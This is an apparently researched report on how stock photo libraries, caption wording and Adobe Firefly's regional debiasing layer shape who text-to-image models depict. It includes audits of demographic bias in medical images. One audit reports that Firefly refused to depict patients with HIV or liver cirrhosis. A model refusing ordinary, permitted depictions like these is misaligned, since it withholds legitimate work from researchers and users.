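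Song also noticed that stock creators often avoid showing a whole person, instead using illustrations, silhouettes, or pictures of only hands and arms so that one image suits more customers. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran suggested nearly the same techniques for a model that has to draw someone the prompt barely describes. Song found that these techniques help only to a limited extent, because hands and outlines still carry many cues to gender and race.

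Such audits concentrate on people, but the same selection applies to rooms and objects. Paul Melcher, a former executive at the picture agency Corbis, writes on the website Kaptur that kitchens online are always clean, empty and modern, and often Western European in design. He is describing online pictures in general, and his evidence is a single image search. He thinks this is because people photograph their own kitchens for practical reasons and rarely post the results. He adds that nobody campaigns for pictures of ordinary kitchens as they do for pictures of a wider range of chief executives, so this default may last longer.

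### The libraries' own corrections

The libraries have known about these criticisms for years. In February 2014, Getty launched the Lean In Collection with the foundation of Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior Facebook executive, to show more women and girls in positions of leadership. According to Marketing-Interactive, Getty's editors vetted each picture by asking, among other things, whether the woman had agency, whether she was speaking or doing something, and whether the picture helped to break stereotypes. Most of the selection described so far had other purposes, but here Getty deliberately chose how women should be shown.

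Barnett describes a later project, Project ShowUs, which Getty started in 2019 with the soap brand Dove and others. It cast real people in place of models. She also mentions Getty collections on Hispanic and Latino people, people of all ages and people with disabilities.

There is some evidence that customers wanted the new pictures. Sales of the Lean In photographs doubled after the launch, according to Marketing-Interactive. Centives' *In Stock Images Women Are Now More Than Just Sex Objects* (2017) summarises an article by the journalist Claire Cain Miller, who compared Getty's best-selling picture for the word "woman" in 2007 and 2017. The first showed a half-naked woman lying on a bed under a towel, and the second showed a woman hiking on rocks. Searches for "female CEO" had risen by 47 per cent.

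It is harder to say how much of this the collection caused. Digiday's *One year in* reports that the most popular picture in 2012 showed a woman leaning against a train window and gazing out with determination. That was two years before Lean In, so taste had apparently already begun to change. Miller's comparison also covers only the most popular picture, which could change while the thousands below it stayed much the same.

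The collection is also small. Aiello and Woodhouse put it at over 7,000 images when they wrote, or about one for every 18,500 of the 130 million pictures that Mandiberg later gathered from all the libraries. A collection this small can hardly change a model's defaults directly, but it could have more effect if other photographers saw it selling and copied it.

Barnett sees search as the main obstacle. New pictures have no download history, so older ones stay at the top of the results, and images of able-bodied white people tend to come first even after a library has added pictures of other people. Arielle Garcia, a privacy officer at the advertising company UM Worldwide, suggested to her that libraries add a step to the ranking so that a search for "firefighters" returns a balanced range of people. Gagliano said that such patterns are technically hard to disrupt and that Getty's results differ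 by region and change every day.

A change in a library's collection could reach a model before customers see it. If a library has 1,000 pictures of firefighters, 100 of them of women, and adds 200 more of women, the share of women rises from 10 to 25 per cent. A developer that licenses the whole set gets the new proportion at once, but customers may notice nothing for years if the first page of results stays the same. A library that only reorders its results would please its customers but leave a licensed training set unchanged.

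By 2025, Getty had offered pictures of people with disabilities for years, but the Barcelona study by Redondo-Arolas and colleagues found none among the results for a smiling person. A customer who types "disability" may well find good pictures, but the plain word "person" evidently didn't bring them up. Whether a model learns the same separation depends on how the captions describe these pictures.

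Adobe's *Building with everyone is just building better* describes a Casting Brief for Adobe Stock, which encourages contributors to cast people who belong to the community they portray and to ask models how they wish to be identified. Adobe also found that its search results for "Indian women at work" were generic and repetitive. It then worked with FemLab, a research cooperative led by Indian women, on new metadata that makes older women, disabled women and a wider range of professions easier to find. Adobe says this led to more relevant content and better searches, but gives no figures.

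### Generated pictures in the libraries

Photographers are no longer the only suppliers. Adobe Stock accepts generated pictures from its contributors, who may make them with other companies' tools. Shutterstock doesn't let contributors upload generated pictures, but it adds pictures that customers make with its own generator to its library, according to iStock. iStock competes with Shutterstock, but it quotes Shutterstock's own policy.

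The practice embarrassed Adobe in April 2024, when Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reported that the company had trained its generator partly on AI-generated images. Adobe had presented Firefly as a "commercially safe" alternative to models like Midjourney, which learned from scraped pictures, but had never made clear that some of Firefly's training images came from those rivals. Futurum Group's *Incorporating Generated Images into Adobe’s Firefly Model* reports that about 5 per cent of the training images were AI-generated and that they came through contributors to Adobe Stock.

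Firefly was therefore less purely stock-trained than its advertising suggested. Midjourney learned what an engineer looks like from the web, a contributor sold Midjourney's pictures of engineers through Adobe Stock, and Firefly was trained on them. A 5 per cent share of the training images can't have changed Firefly's average output much. With the same invented gap as before, between 90 and 70 per cent men, it would have shifted the default by one percentage point.

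The more interesting possibility is a loop, in which each model's output goes into the library and the next model trains on it. Suppose that photographs of engineers show men in a share h of cases, that generated pictures make up a share g of every new training set, and that each model exaggerates the proportion of men it was trained on by a fixed amount δ. After many rounds the proportion of men in the training set settles at

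h + gδ / (1 − g)

With an exaggeration of 10 percentage points, the loop adds about half a point if 5 per cent of the pictures are generated, and 10 points if half are. If the models reproduce their training data faithfully, there is no exaggeration and the loop adds nothing. The loop can also increase the skew in one attribute and reduce it in another. Redondo-Arolas and colleagues found that the people in generated collections were younger than those in photographic ones but closer to an even split of men and women, so a loop might make the people in stock pictures younger while reducing the surplus of women.

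Even when g is 5 per cent overall, it could be large for subjects on which the library has few photographs, such as prosthetic limbs. *Do Bogus AI Images of Amputees Hurt Anyone?*, an article in Amplitude, a magazine for people living with limb loss, reports that generated images routinely appeared near the top of Adobe Stock's results for "amputee" and "prosthetic". One, labelled "Man with modern prosthetic leg", showed the leg with natural toes. Others turned amputees into armoured cyborgs. A generator trained on few photographs of real prosthetic legs draws them badly, and a contributor who doesn't notice the errors uploads the picture labelled as a prosthetic leg. A later model trained on the library may then learn to draw prosthetic legs with natural toes.

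Researchers have yet to measure such a loop in a stock library. They would need to know the share of generated pictures for each subject, which search results may not show because a picture's place in them may reflect ranking as much as how many such pictures there are. They would also need to compare successive models trained on the same library with and without the generated pictures. Photographers may start to imitate generated pictures that sell, which would change h as well, so researchers would need to track photographers' work too.

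Adobe labels generated pictures so that customers can exclude them from a search, but the labels don't always work. In PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock Photo Websites ‘Unusable’* (2025), a designer describes switching on that filter and still downloading pictures with the unfinished edges typical of AI. A developer that relied on the same labels to keep generated pictures out of its training data would let those through too.

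## How do stock captions decide what a model adds when a prompt is silent?

In the invented library described earlier, half the pictures of engineers showed women, but a model trained on them would draw mostly men because the captions mentioned gender more often for women. Whether real captions have this effect depends on what libraries ask contributors to write and what contributors choose to mention.

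### What contributors write about people

On Adobe Stock, each picture has a short title and a separate list of keywords. Adobe's *Tips for effective titles and keywords*, last updated in August 2026, recommends a title of under 70 characters about the most visually important thing in the picture. It allows up to 49 keywords, and the first ten affect search ranking most. Adobe advises contributors to "think like a buyer", and its suggested keywords for people include "Black woman", "senior man", "female", "male" and "non-binary".

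A short title has little room to describe a person. In one of Adobe's own examples, "Senior woman flexing her muscles on beach", the title includes the woman's age and gender, perhaps because few people expect a senior woman to flex her muscles, but "Caucasian" appears only in the keywords.

Adobe's *Model release requirements* make a model's ethnicity, race and heritage optional information, which contributors should give only with the model's full awareness and consent. Adobe's *Account and submission guidelines* require respectful and inclusive wording and prohibit slurs.

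Shutterstock doesn't want contributors to guess at a model's identity, including gender, age and race. It prefers that they get these details from the model, along with informed consent to submit them. One of Shutterstock's sample titles describes a "smiling young African American couple". Another, for a picture of a girl with Down syndrome, gives her disability but not her ethnicity, and "caucasian" appears only as a keyword. A contributor who imitated both examples would put a Black couple's ethnicity in the title but leave out a white girl's.

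The advice not to guess a subject's ethnicity applies equally to every group, so it needn't skew the captions. It would skew them if contributors asked subjects about their ethnicity mainly when they expected customers to search for it.

Some listings for mechanics and engineers show a similar difference for gender. Getty Images' *Female motor mechanic standing in a garage* and *Portrait of young beautiful engineer woman working in factory building* include the person's gender in the title. Getty Images' *Auto mechanic working on gasoline engine* has "Males" and "African-American People" only as keywords, and Adobe Stock's *Young auto mechanic near car in service center* does the same with "male" and "caucasian".

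Four listings are too few to show how common this is, and there are exceptions. Masterfile's *a portrait of a caucasian female mechanic in a car repair shop* gives both race and gender in the title, and Masterfile describes other pictures as showing "Caucasian male and female car mechanics". The upload form described in pocstock's *Content Guidelines* has tags for race, ethnicity, age and gender, which would make it easier for contributors to describe everyone in the same terms.

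A scraper that collects only the title of Getty's image of a male mechanic gets a caption that doesn't mention his gender. A developer that licenses the keywords and trains on them also gets the word "Males".

### The arithmetic of marking

People tend to mention what their readers wouldn't expect. Most readers wouldn't assume a mechanic is a woman, so "female mechanic" tells them something new, while the "male" in "male mechanic" seems unnecessary. Stock contributors have another reason to write this way, because a customer who wants a picture of a woman will probably search for "female mechanic", and one who searches only for "mechanic" may be content with a man.

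The effect on unmarked captions is easy to calculate. Let p(a) be the share of group a among the pictures of some occupation, and m(a) the rate at which captions for that group state the attribute. The group's share among the unmarked captions is then

u(a) = p(a)(1 − m(a)) / Σ_b p(b)(1 − m(b))

where the sum runs over all the groups. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured these rates for mechanics in captions from the web. The captions gave the gender of 68 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men.

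Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 100 of them of women. At those rates, 32 pictures of women and 630 of men have unmarked captions. Women therefore appear in about 4.8 per cent of the unmarked pictures, less than half their share of the collection, but in about one in five of the marked pictures.

For two groups, the formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an unmarked picture shows a woman are the odds in the whole collection multiplied by

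(1 − m(women)) / (1 − m(men))

For the mechanics this factor is 0.32/0.70, or about 0.46, regardless of how many women the collection contains. If half the mechanics were women, women would make up only 31 per cent of the unmarked pictures. A library that adds pictures of women and captions every one "female mechanic" does little for customers who type "mechanic" alone, and perhaps little to change the model's default.

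The factor is 1 if captions mention gender equally often for both groups, whatever the rate. It exceeds 1 if, for example, contributors usually write "male nurse" for a man and "nurse" for a woman. The pictures captioned just "nurse" then contain an even larger share of women than the collection does. Likewise, if captions mention ethnicity more often for Black people than for white people, the pictures captioned just "person" will be whiter than the library.

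The formula describes the captions but only roughly predicts a model's output. A model also applies what it learns from marked captions to the plain word, which should pull the default back towards the mix in the whole collection.

### Measuring the effect in Stable Diffusion

Seshadri and colleagues tried to explain why image models seemed to exaggerate the stereotypes in their training data, which was puzzling because training rewards a model for matching the data. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. These versions are now old, but at the time anyone could search their training data.

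The researchers chose 62 occupations, ranging from chief executive, where the training pictures showed mostly men, to dietitian, where they showed mostly women. For each occupation, they took a random sample of 500 training pictures whose captions contained the word. They also generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, which asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work, without mentioning gender. They used CLIP to classify apparent gender in both sets and kept only pictures with a single face and a confident classification. When seven people checked 200 of the pictures, CLIP's classifications matched the majority's 98 per cent of the time.

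For each occupation and prompt, they calculated

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. A positive result means that the model is further from an even split than its data. If women make up 25 per cent of the training pictures and 10 per cent of the generated ones, for example, the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

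The average for version 1.4 was 12.57 points. But 59.5 per cent of the training captions specified gender, while none of the prompts did, so the two were not directly comparable. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only captions that didn't specify gender. In another test, they replaced the random sample with the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt, as judged by a language model. Finally, they applied both restrictions together.

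| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All that contain the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only those without gender information | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Only those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar to the prompts and without gender information | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Excluding marked captions removed about a third of the apparent amplification in both versions, and the two restrictions together removed about two-thirds. When the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points, though it was 2.05 points for the unmarked captions alone. Stable Diffusion thus came close to reproducing the mix in its training pictures when its prompts resembled its training captions.

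Their main example is the engineer. Women appear in 25 per cent of the training pictures with that word in the caption, 40 per cent of those with marked captions, and 10 per cent of those with unmarked ones. Women also make up 10 per cent of the generated engineers, the same share as in the pictures with unmarked captions. These percentages imply that half the captions are marked, with marking rates of 80 per cent for women and 40 per cent for men. Putting those rates into the formula also gives 10 per cent.

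In the full results, women make up 20.6 per cent of the training pictures of engineers. In version 1.4's pictures, between 0 and 2.6 per cent of engineers were women, depending on the prompt. Version 1.5 reached 10.6 per cent with the prompt for a face but stayed below 2 per cent with the other three. Marking can explain a fall to about 10 per cent, but something else must explain the rest.

The results for mechanics vary even more between prompts. Women appear in 17.6 per cent of the training pictures of mechanics, and with the measured marking rates the formula gives 8.9 per cent for those with unmarked captions. Version 1.4 produced women in less than 2 per cent of images with three of the prompts, and in 35.3 per cent when asked for a mechanic at work.

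### What marking leaves unexplained

The remaining amplification depends on the prompt. With both restrictions in place, it was 1.11 points for the prompt about a face and 8.72 for the portrait. The researchers could rule out a true average of zero for the portrait and at-work prompts, but not for the face and smiling ones. In version 1.4's images of attorneys, women made up 9.4 per cent when the prompt said "portrait photo" and 65.1 per cent when it said "at work". Neither phrase mentions gender, but each may be more common in captions for one gender than the other.

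Captions can also convey gender indirectly. One from the training data describes a "muscular bearded athlete". The test for gender information looked for gendered nouns, pronouns and first names, so it would have counted this caption as unmarked. The text encoder, CLIP, is another possible cause, but Seshadri and colleagues could not check it because its training data are not public.

The averages also omit some of the largest discrepancies, because the researchers excluded occupations in which the training pictures leaned towards one gender and the generated pictures towards the other. Their formula doesn't treat a reversal as amplification. In the training data 65.2 per cent of supervisors were women, but only 18.3 per cent of those version 1.4 generated with the face prompt were women, and fewer with the other prompts. If marking alone caused this, captions would have to omit gender about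 eight times as often for men as for women. For mechanics, they omitted it a little over twice as often.

The study also didn't retrain the model on altered captions, so it doesn't prove that marking shapes defaults. Its finding that unmarked captions are a better guide to the output than all captions together is consistent with that idea.

### Are these stock captions?

Seshadri and colleagues took their captions from LAION, most of which doesn't come from stock libraries, and they counted first names as gender information. News captions usually name people, but captions for creative stock pictures rarely do, so the 59.5 per cent figure can't be used as an estimate for a stock library. The gap between women and men could be wider or narrower there, and nobody appears to have measured it.

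Some of the captions they print read like stock captions. One begins "Portrait of smiling young female mechanic" and goes on to mention the car part she is inspecting and the repair shop. Another describes a salesperson with crossed arms in a hardware store. A web search for the mechanic caption finds similar listings on stock sites, but not the caption itself. LAION stores a web address with every caption, so someone with a copy of the list could look up the address for this one, although it might belong to a customer who bought the picture.

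The captions closest to the prompts also read like stock captions. For "teacher", they include "Portrait of a smiling teacher in a classroom", whereas the random sample includes captions about named music and art teachers. A prompt that names only an occupation resembles the caption of a creative stock photo, in which an anonymous person poses as an example of that occupation. Stock could therefore influence what a model generates from such prompts more than its share of the dataset suggests. But the captions closest to "president" are mostly for official portraits of American presidents, so selecting the closest captions can also favor images other than stock.

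A larger study supports the general link between web data and defaults. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in an earlier LAION dataset. They then compared the share of women in the training pictures with the share in pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 for each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". A straight-line fit accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation between words.

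Girrbach and colleagues did not separate marked from unmarked captions, so their result is compatible with a strong effect of marking or with none. If marking lowered the share of women in most male-dominated occupations, the words would still rank in much the same order, and a line could still fit them well. Their results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't white, so the evidence that captions shape defaults is mostly about gender.

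### Does recaptioning break the link?

Recaptioning removes contributors' wording before training, so it might also remove the effects of marking. OpenAI used it on a large scale for DALL-E 3, its 2023 image model. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues argued that people who write captions describe the main subject and leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen or the number and colour of objects. The researchers trained a captioning model to include such details. Its output made up 95 per cent of the captions used to train DALL-E 3, and the rest were the original text.

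Betker and colleagues also warned that an image model would learn the patterns in the captioning model's output. Their examples were stylistic, such as always starting with "a" or ending with a full stop, and they kept some original captions partly to counteract this. If the generated captions mentioned gender for women but not for men, the image model would learn that pattern too.

DALL-E 3 still had clear defaults. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, and the model tended towards a Western point of view. OpenAI likened these tendencies to those of DALL-E 2, so the new captions had apparently not changed them much.

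The people in Mandiberg's count of stock pictures also tended to be white, young and female, and OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on licensed as well as public pictures. Stock pictures may therefore have contributed to the model's skew, but there are other possible explanations. The people in the trial may have asked for women more often. OpenAI had also loosened its filters for sexual imagery, and the earlier, stricter filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women from the training data. OpenAI responded to the skew by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to prompts that didn't specify them.

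Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of captions in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*. They further trained several copies of Stable Diffusion 1.1 on the same million pictures in the same order, changing only the captions. One copy got the original web text, and others got captions from the model InternVL2 that were either long or of random length. Each copy then generated 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations.

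Averaged over the occupations, about 68 per cent of the people in the training pictures were men. InternVL2's captions had nearly the same proportion of male references, while the web captions had only about 41 per cent. The copies of the model trained on InternVL2's captions showed men in about 70 per cent of their pictures, close to the share in the training data. The copy trained on web captions showed men in about 62 per cent, and the original model in 52 per cent.

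These results show that captions affect defaults even when the pictures stay the same, but they don't fit the marking formula well. Men made up 68 per cent of the pictures but only 41 per cent of the gender references in the web captions, so those captions must have mentioned gender about three times as often for women as for men. Men should then have dominated the unmarked captions, and the copy trained on the web captions should have shown men in more than 68 per cent of its pictures, but the actual share was lower.

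One possible reason is that this copy learned less from the new pictures. It started at 52 per cent, and web captions are often vague or unrelated to the picture, so it may have moved only part of the way towards the new data. A clean test would be to train models from scratch with captions that differ only in how often they mention gender. Brack and colleagues conclude that the relationship between captions and output is complex. For example, men made up less than 30 per cent of psychologists in both the training pictures and the captions, but about 80 per cent in the generated pictures, perhaps because the dataset had few psychologists.

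The experiment also measured details other than gender. When given a very short prompt, a copy trained on long captions tended to produce plain grey backgrounds and pictures that looked alike. Its training captions had always described the background, so it had little training on prompts that left it out. Using captions of random length reduced the problem. Long captions therefore don't remove a model's defaults for short prompts, and can make those defaults blander.

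### What captioning models mention

InternVL2's captions seem to have mentioned gender about equally often for men and women, since the proportions of men and women in the captions nearly matched those in the pictures. A developer trying to avoid marking would want this balance, but it is an average for one model. One sample picture from Brack and colleagues shows someone on a distant cliff above a fjord. A smaller captioning model produced "man on a cliff", while InternVL2 and a larger version of the smaller model used "person" or "lone figure". A captioning model that uses "man" when the person's gender is unclear would add a skew that wasn't in the original text.

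Small differences matter more when nearly all of a model's captions include gender. Suppose they include it for 95 per cent of women and 80 per cent of men, and use "person" for everyone else. The factor in the formula is then 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, compared with 0.46 for the mechanics in Seshadri and colleagues' data. In a collection with 10 per cent women, only 2.7 per cent of the pictures with unmarked captions would show a woman. There would be fewer unmarked captions than when people wrote them, which might limit their influence, but the pictures they describe would be skewed further towards men.

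Girrbach and colleagues used a later model from the same series to describe people in LAION, and published four of its captions. Two include the word "woman" and the other two only "person". None gives anyone's ethnicity directly, though one mentions "traditional Middle Eastern attire". Four examples are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest one way ethnicity could remain in recaptioned data. If ethnicity appears in captions only when clothing makes it obvious, an image model has little chance to learn that a Middle Eastern engineer might wear a hard hat and jeans.

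Captions that leave out ethnicity could also make it harder for a prompt to specify it. If no caption mentioned ethnicity, there would be no skew from mentioning it for some people and not others, and a faithful model would reproduce the mix in its training pictures. But it would have no examples connecting the word "Asian" with a person's appearance, unless its text encoder supplied the connection. OpenAI found a different problem in DALL-E 3. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian but left the ethnicity of the violinist beside him open, she tended to look Asian as well. Describing the guitarist as African did not have this effect on her.

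### When another model completes the prompt

Recaptioning has since become standard. Brack and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion adopted it with version 3 and that another image model, Playground v3, trained on synthetic captions alone. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained entirely on public datasets, including one from Pexels, a site that offers free stock photographs. The 11 datasets had equal weight in the main training run, so Pexels supplied about 9 per cent of the pictures used in it. A captioning model, Qwen3-VL, described every picture in response to the request "Describe the image in detail using one paragraph." The request contains no instruction about gender or ethnicity, so whether the captions included them depended on the captioning model's default behaviour.

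Zeng and colleagues also tested how training on such captions affects a model's handling of short prompts. They trained versions of their model with different proportions of long and short captions and scored each on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the objects, colours and arrangements in a brief prompt. The version trained only on long captions scored 0.17 out of 1 with the short prompts, but 0.73 when a language model first expanded them into paragraphs. This was higher than any version's score with the short prompts. They therefore trained i1 on long captions alone and use a language model to rewrite users' prompts.

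This changes where the default comes from. A user types "a photo of an engineer", and the language model may turn it into a paragraph about a woman in a hard hat before the image model receives anything. Let r(man) be the share of rewritten prompts that describe the engineer as a man, and r(open) the share that leave gender out. If the image model follows explicit instructions, men appear in a share

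r(man) + r(open) · u(man)

of the pictures, where u(man) is the image model's own default for a long prompt that doesn't mention gender. If 30 per cent of the rewritten prompts specify a man, 50 per cent a woman, and the rest leave it open, an image model that draws men 90 per cent of the time will show them in 48 per cent of the final pictures.

Stock captions would affect that result mainly through the 20 per cent of prompts left open, unless the language model had learned its own idea of an engineer partly from stock text. In this test, Zeng and colleagues asked for a descriptive paragraph that kept every item in the original prompt, and they gave no guidance on whom to depict. They did not measure how often the rewritten prompts specify a gender or an ethnicity, although for a model used in this way, that rate could matter more than anything a contributor wrote about an engineer.

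## Does a model trained mainly on stock depict people differently?

Adobe's Firefly is the best available model for comparing training mainly on stock pictures with training mainly on scraped ones. If stock has a distinct effect on who appears in generated images, Firefly should depict doctors and patients differently from Midjourney or Stable Diffusion.

Firefly does depict people differently from its rivals, but audits disagree about how. In two audits of pictures made in 2024, Firefly showed a larger share of people with dark skin than any of the rivals tested. In a third, its people were whiter than those of three other generators. The most likely reason is Firefly's debiasing layer, which sets people's appearance partly according to the user's country.

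Adobe writes that early Firefly models reinforced stereotypes, and that prompts such as "CEO" and "doctor" often returned a limited set of identities. This is the closest thing to a public description of how the library affected the model's output, but Adobe gives no counts and doesn't say whether a debiasing layer was already running. Adobe also changed the training data and metadata in response. *Harm and Bias Evaluation and Solution for Adobe Firefly*, a presentation by an Adobe manager (Li, 2024), lists the company's methods, which include acquiring new data to close gaps. Firefly's training set therefore isn't simply Adobe Stock as a customer would find it.

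### How the debiasing layer works

In an interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *VP of Generative AI at Adobe Alexandru Costin*, Costin described how Adobe tries to counter biases that its model learned from its training data. According to a summary on the website TubeGraph, a "person detector" first checks whether the prompt refers to people, often through a job title such as "lawyer". If it does, the system introduces a distribution of skin tones, genders and age groups based on the country the request came from.

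Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* describes the regional part in similar terms. Adobe assigns values for the mix of races or skin tones in each region, so that a non-specific prompt like "woman" returns people representative of that region. According to Li's slides, Adobe increases variety "during prompt inference", meaning while the product is in use, and has different strategies for different regions.

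Suppose a user in Texas and a user in Osaka both ask for "a photo of an engineer". The detector recognises the job title in both prompts. The layer then picks a skin tone, gender and age, using the US values for the first user and the Japanese values for the second. Both requests go to the same image model, with instructions to draw an engineer with those traits. If the model follows these instructions, the mix of people in Adobe Stock has no effect on the engineer's skin tone.

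Adobe writes that debiasing applies "country or cultural specifics to prompts" but doesn't explain exactly how. A post on Adobe's user forum gives a clue. In *Why would it add things about race?*, dennis_2510 (2025) described asking Firefly for a sign telling employees to wash their hands before returning to work, and getting signs with the words "Asian", "latinx" and "Light skinned". A volunteer on the forum got similar results with Firefly's Image 4 model and guessed that Firefly was adding words about diversity to the prompt, then treating them as text for the sign. That would make sense if "employees" had triggered the person detector, even though the picture didn't need any people.

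Firefly's apparent prompt rewriting may change more than the people in an image. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch gave the same four prompts to Firefly, Midjourney and the Russian model Kandinsky. In *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*, the reporter Naiara Bellio concludes that Firefly seems to rewrite prompts to vary skin tone and gender. Firefly also adapted flags and backgrounds to the user's country. It showed presidential candidates on Spanish streets to a user in Spain and on German streets to a user in Germany, although neither country elects a president by popular vote.

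Customers could easily be unaware of this. In its German data sheet on ethics and bias, Adobe concedes that data are never free of bias and describes a committee and a review board that examine new features. The data sheet doesn't mention that a picture depends on the customer's location.

### When the correction goes wrong

Many customers learned of the regional rule when it produced the wrong images. In a long forum thread, *Regional bias in images* (2024), started by gino349578368ax4, the first complaint came from a user who asked for city scenes and kept getting the Andean countryside. A user in Switzerland reported asking for stand-up comedians and getting people dressed like cowherds. Office scenes had the Alps in the windows. A user in Japan complained that a request for a white couple holding hands could return an Asian couple in kimonos in front of Mount Fuji.

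The country or cultural details that Adobe adds to prompts may account for the costumes. If the layer adds a word like "Swiss", the image model would draw what it learned from pictures captioned with that word. A photographer has little reason to label a picture of a Zurich office "Swiss", because it will sell better as an office that could be anywhere. A picture of a man in traditional dress on an alpine meadow sells because it is Swiss, so the caption includes the word. The model would then associate being Swiss with traditional dress. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it is right, the layer keeps the library from determining skin tone but introduces the library's stereotypes of Switzerland.

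In February 2024, Google shut down the image generator in its Gemini chatbot after critics showed that it depicted America's Founding Fathers as Black and refused to depict white people. The following month, *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Firefly also drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787.

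A prompt for "German soldiers in 1945" doesn't specify skin colour, but the date and the army largely determine it. A layer that only checks whether the prompt names an ethnicity would miss this and add one. Another of Albergotti's examples is harder to excuse, because the prompt specified the person's race and sex. When asked for a comic-book character who was an old white man, Firefly drew one, along with a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. Albergotti found a customer who had made almost the same complaint in May 2023.

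Adobe replied that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events". It called the pictures "inadvertently off base" and said it could fix such problems by retraining the model or adjusting filters.

Albergotti points out that Google and Adobe trained their models on very different data, Google's on a scrape of the web and Adobe's on a stock library. The data alone is unlikely to explain why both models produced images of Black Vikings, so the cause is almost certainly the correction that both companies applied.

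### Three audits of Firefly

The earliest of the three audits, *Gender and Ethnicity Bias of Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Currie, Hewis and colleagues, 2024), used four models in March 2024 to depict radiologists, nuclear medicine physicians, radiographers and nuclear medicine technologists. The 184 pictures of individuals and groups contained 391 people. Three reviewers independently judged each person's apparent gender and skin tone.

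| Model | Men | Light skin |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly 2 | 42.9% | 70.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 56.2% | 84.8% |
| DALL-E 3 | 65.6% | 94.8% |
| Midjourney 5.2 | 76.7% | 100% |

Firefly was the only one of the four models to show more women than men. But both Firefly and DALL-E 3 had been corrected to change how they depicted people. OpenAI had ChatGPT add descriptions of people to prompts for DALL-E 3, and 94.8 per cent of the medical staff in DALL-E 3's images still had light skin. The gap between the two models could therefore reflect how strongly each company intervened as much as what it trained on.

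Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color* reports an even larger difference in a study by Lucie Joerg and colleagues. In June and July 2024, they gave four models the prompt "Generate a photo of a person with [skin condition]" for 20 common conditions and collected 4,000 pictures. Two raters classified skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types, from very pale to very dark. Firefly showed dark skin in 38.1 per cent of its pictures, compared with 8.7 per cent for Stable Diffusion, 6.0 per cent for ChatGPT-4o and 3.9 per cent for Midjourney.

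Joerg and colleagues compared these shares with the American census, and all but Firefly's differed significantly from it. The census records race instead of skin tone, so the match depends on how the team translated one into the other. According to ConsultantLive's *Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Limited Diversity Observed in AI-Generated Dermatologic Images*, they counted skin as dark if it was above type IV. Overall, 10.2 per cent of the pictures showed dark skin, well below the simple average of the four models, so Firefly must have supplied fewer than a quarter of them.

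The third audit is the largest, and the only one in which Firefly did badly on ethnicity. Wiegand, Jung and colleagues generated 9,060 pictures for *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence* in February and October 2024, using the prompt "Photo of the face of a patient with [disease]". The pictures covered 29 diseases, usually with 80 per disease from each generator. Firefly refused to depict patients with HIV or liver cirrhosis, so its pictures covered only 27. Two raters judged each picture, and a third joined them when they disagreed.

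| Generator | White | Men | Normal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 87% | 49% | 96% |
| Midjourney | 78% | 42% | 93% |
| Bing Image Generator | 68% | 55% | 88% |
| Meta Imagine | 28% | 48% | 93% |
| Comparison figure | 20% | 52% | 63% |

The comparison figures for race and sex come from real patients with these diseases, pooled across studies, and the one for weight comes from the general population. For 14 of the diseases, which mostly affect a particular age group, sex or ethnicity, the researchers also checked whether the generators got that characteristic right. Midjourney did so for nine and Firefly for two. For example, Firefly showed some prostate cancer patients as women and some patients with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, as men.

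### Why the audits disagree

The findings conflict partly because the studies used different standards. Joerg and colleagues compared Firefly with the US population, while Wiegand and colleagues compared it with patients around the world. A generator that perfectly matched the local population wherever it was used would pass the first test in New York but fail the second in Munich.

The pictures themselves were also very different, and neither the change of standard nor the difference between race and skin tone can explain that. Raters would count many East Asian people as light-skinned but not as White, so the share of Firefly's patients with light skin was probably above 87 per cent. That is much higher than the 70.3 per cent of imaging staff with light skin in the first audit.

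Location could explain the gap. An Adobe employee confirmed the regional rule on the company's forum in August 2025, in reply to itsf999 (2025), in *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen*. Firefly uses the customer's location to choose similar ethnicities, and if the customer connects through a VPN, which routes traffic through another place, it uses the VPN's location. The three teams worked in different places:

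| Prompts asked for | Where the researchers work | Firefly's result |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging staff | Australia, Texas and California | 70.3% light skin |
| People with skin conditions | New York State | 61.9% not dark |
| Patients | Munich (corresponding author) | 87% White |

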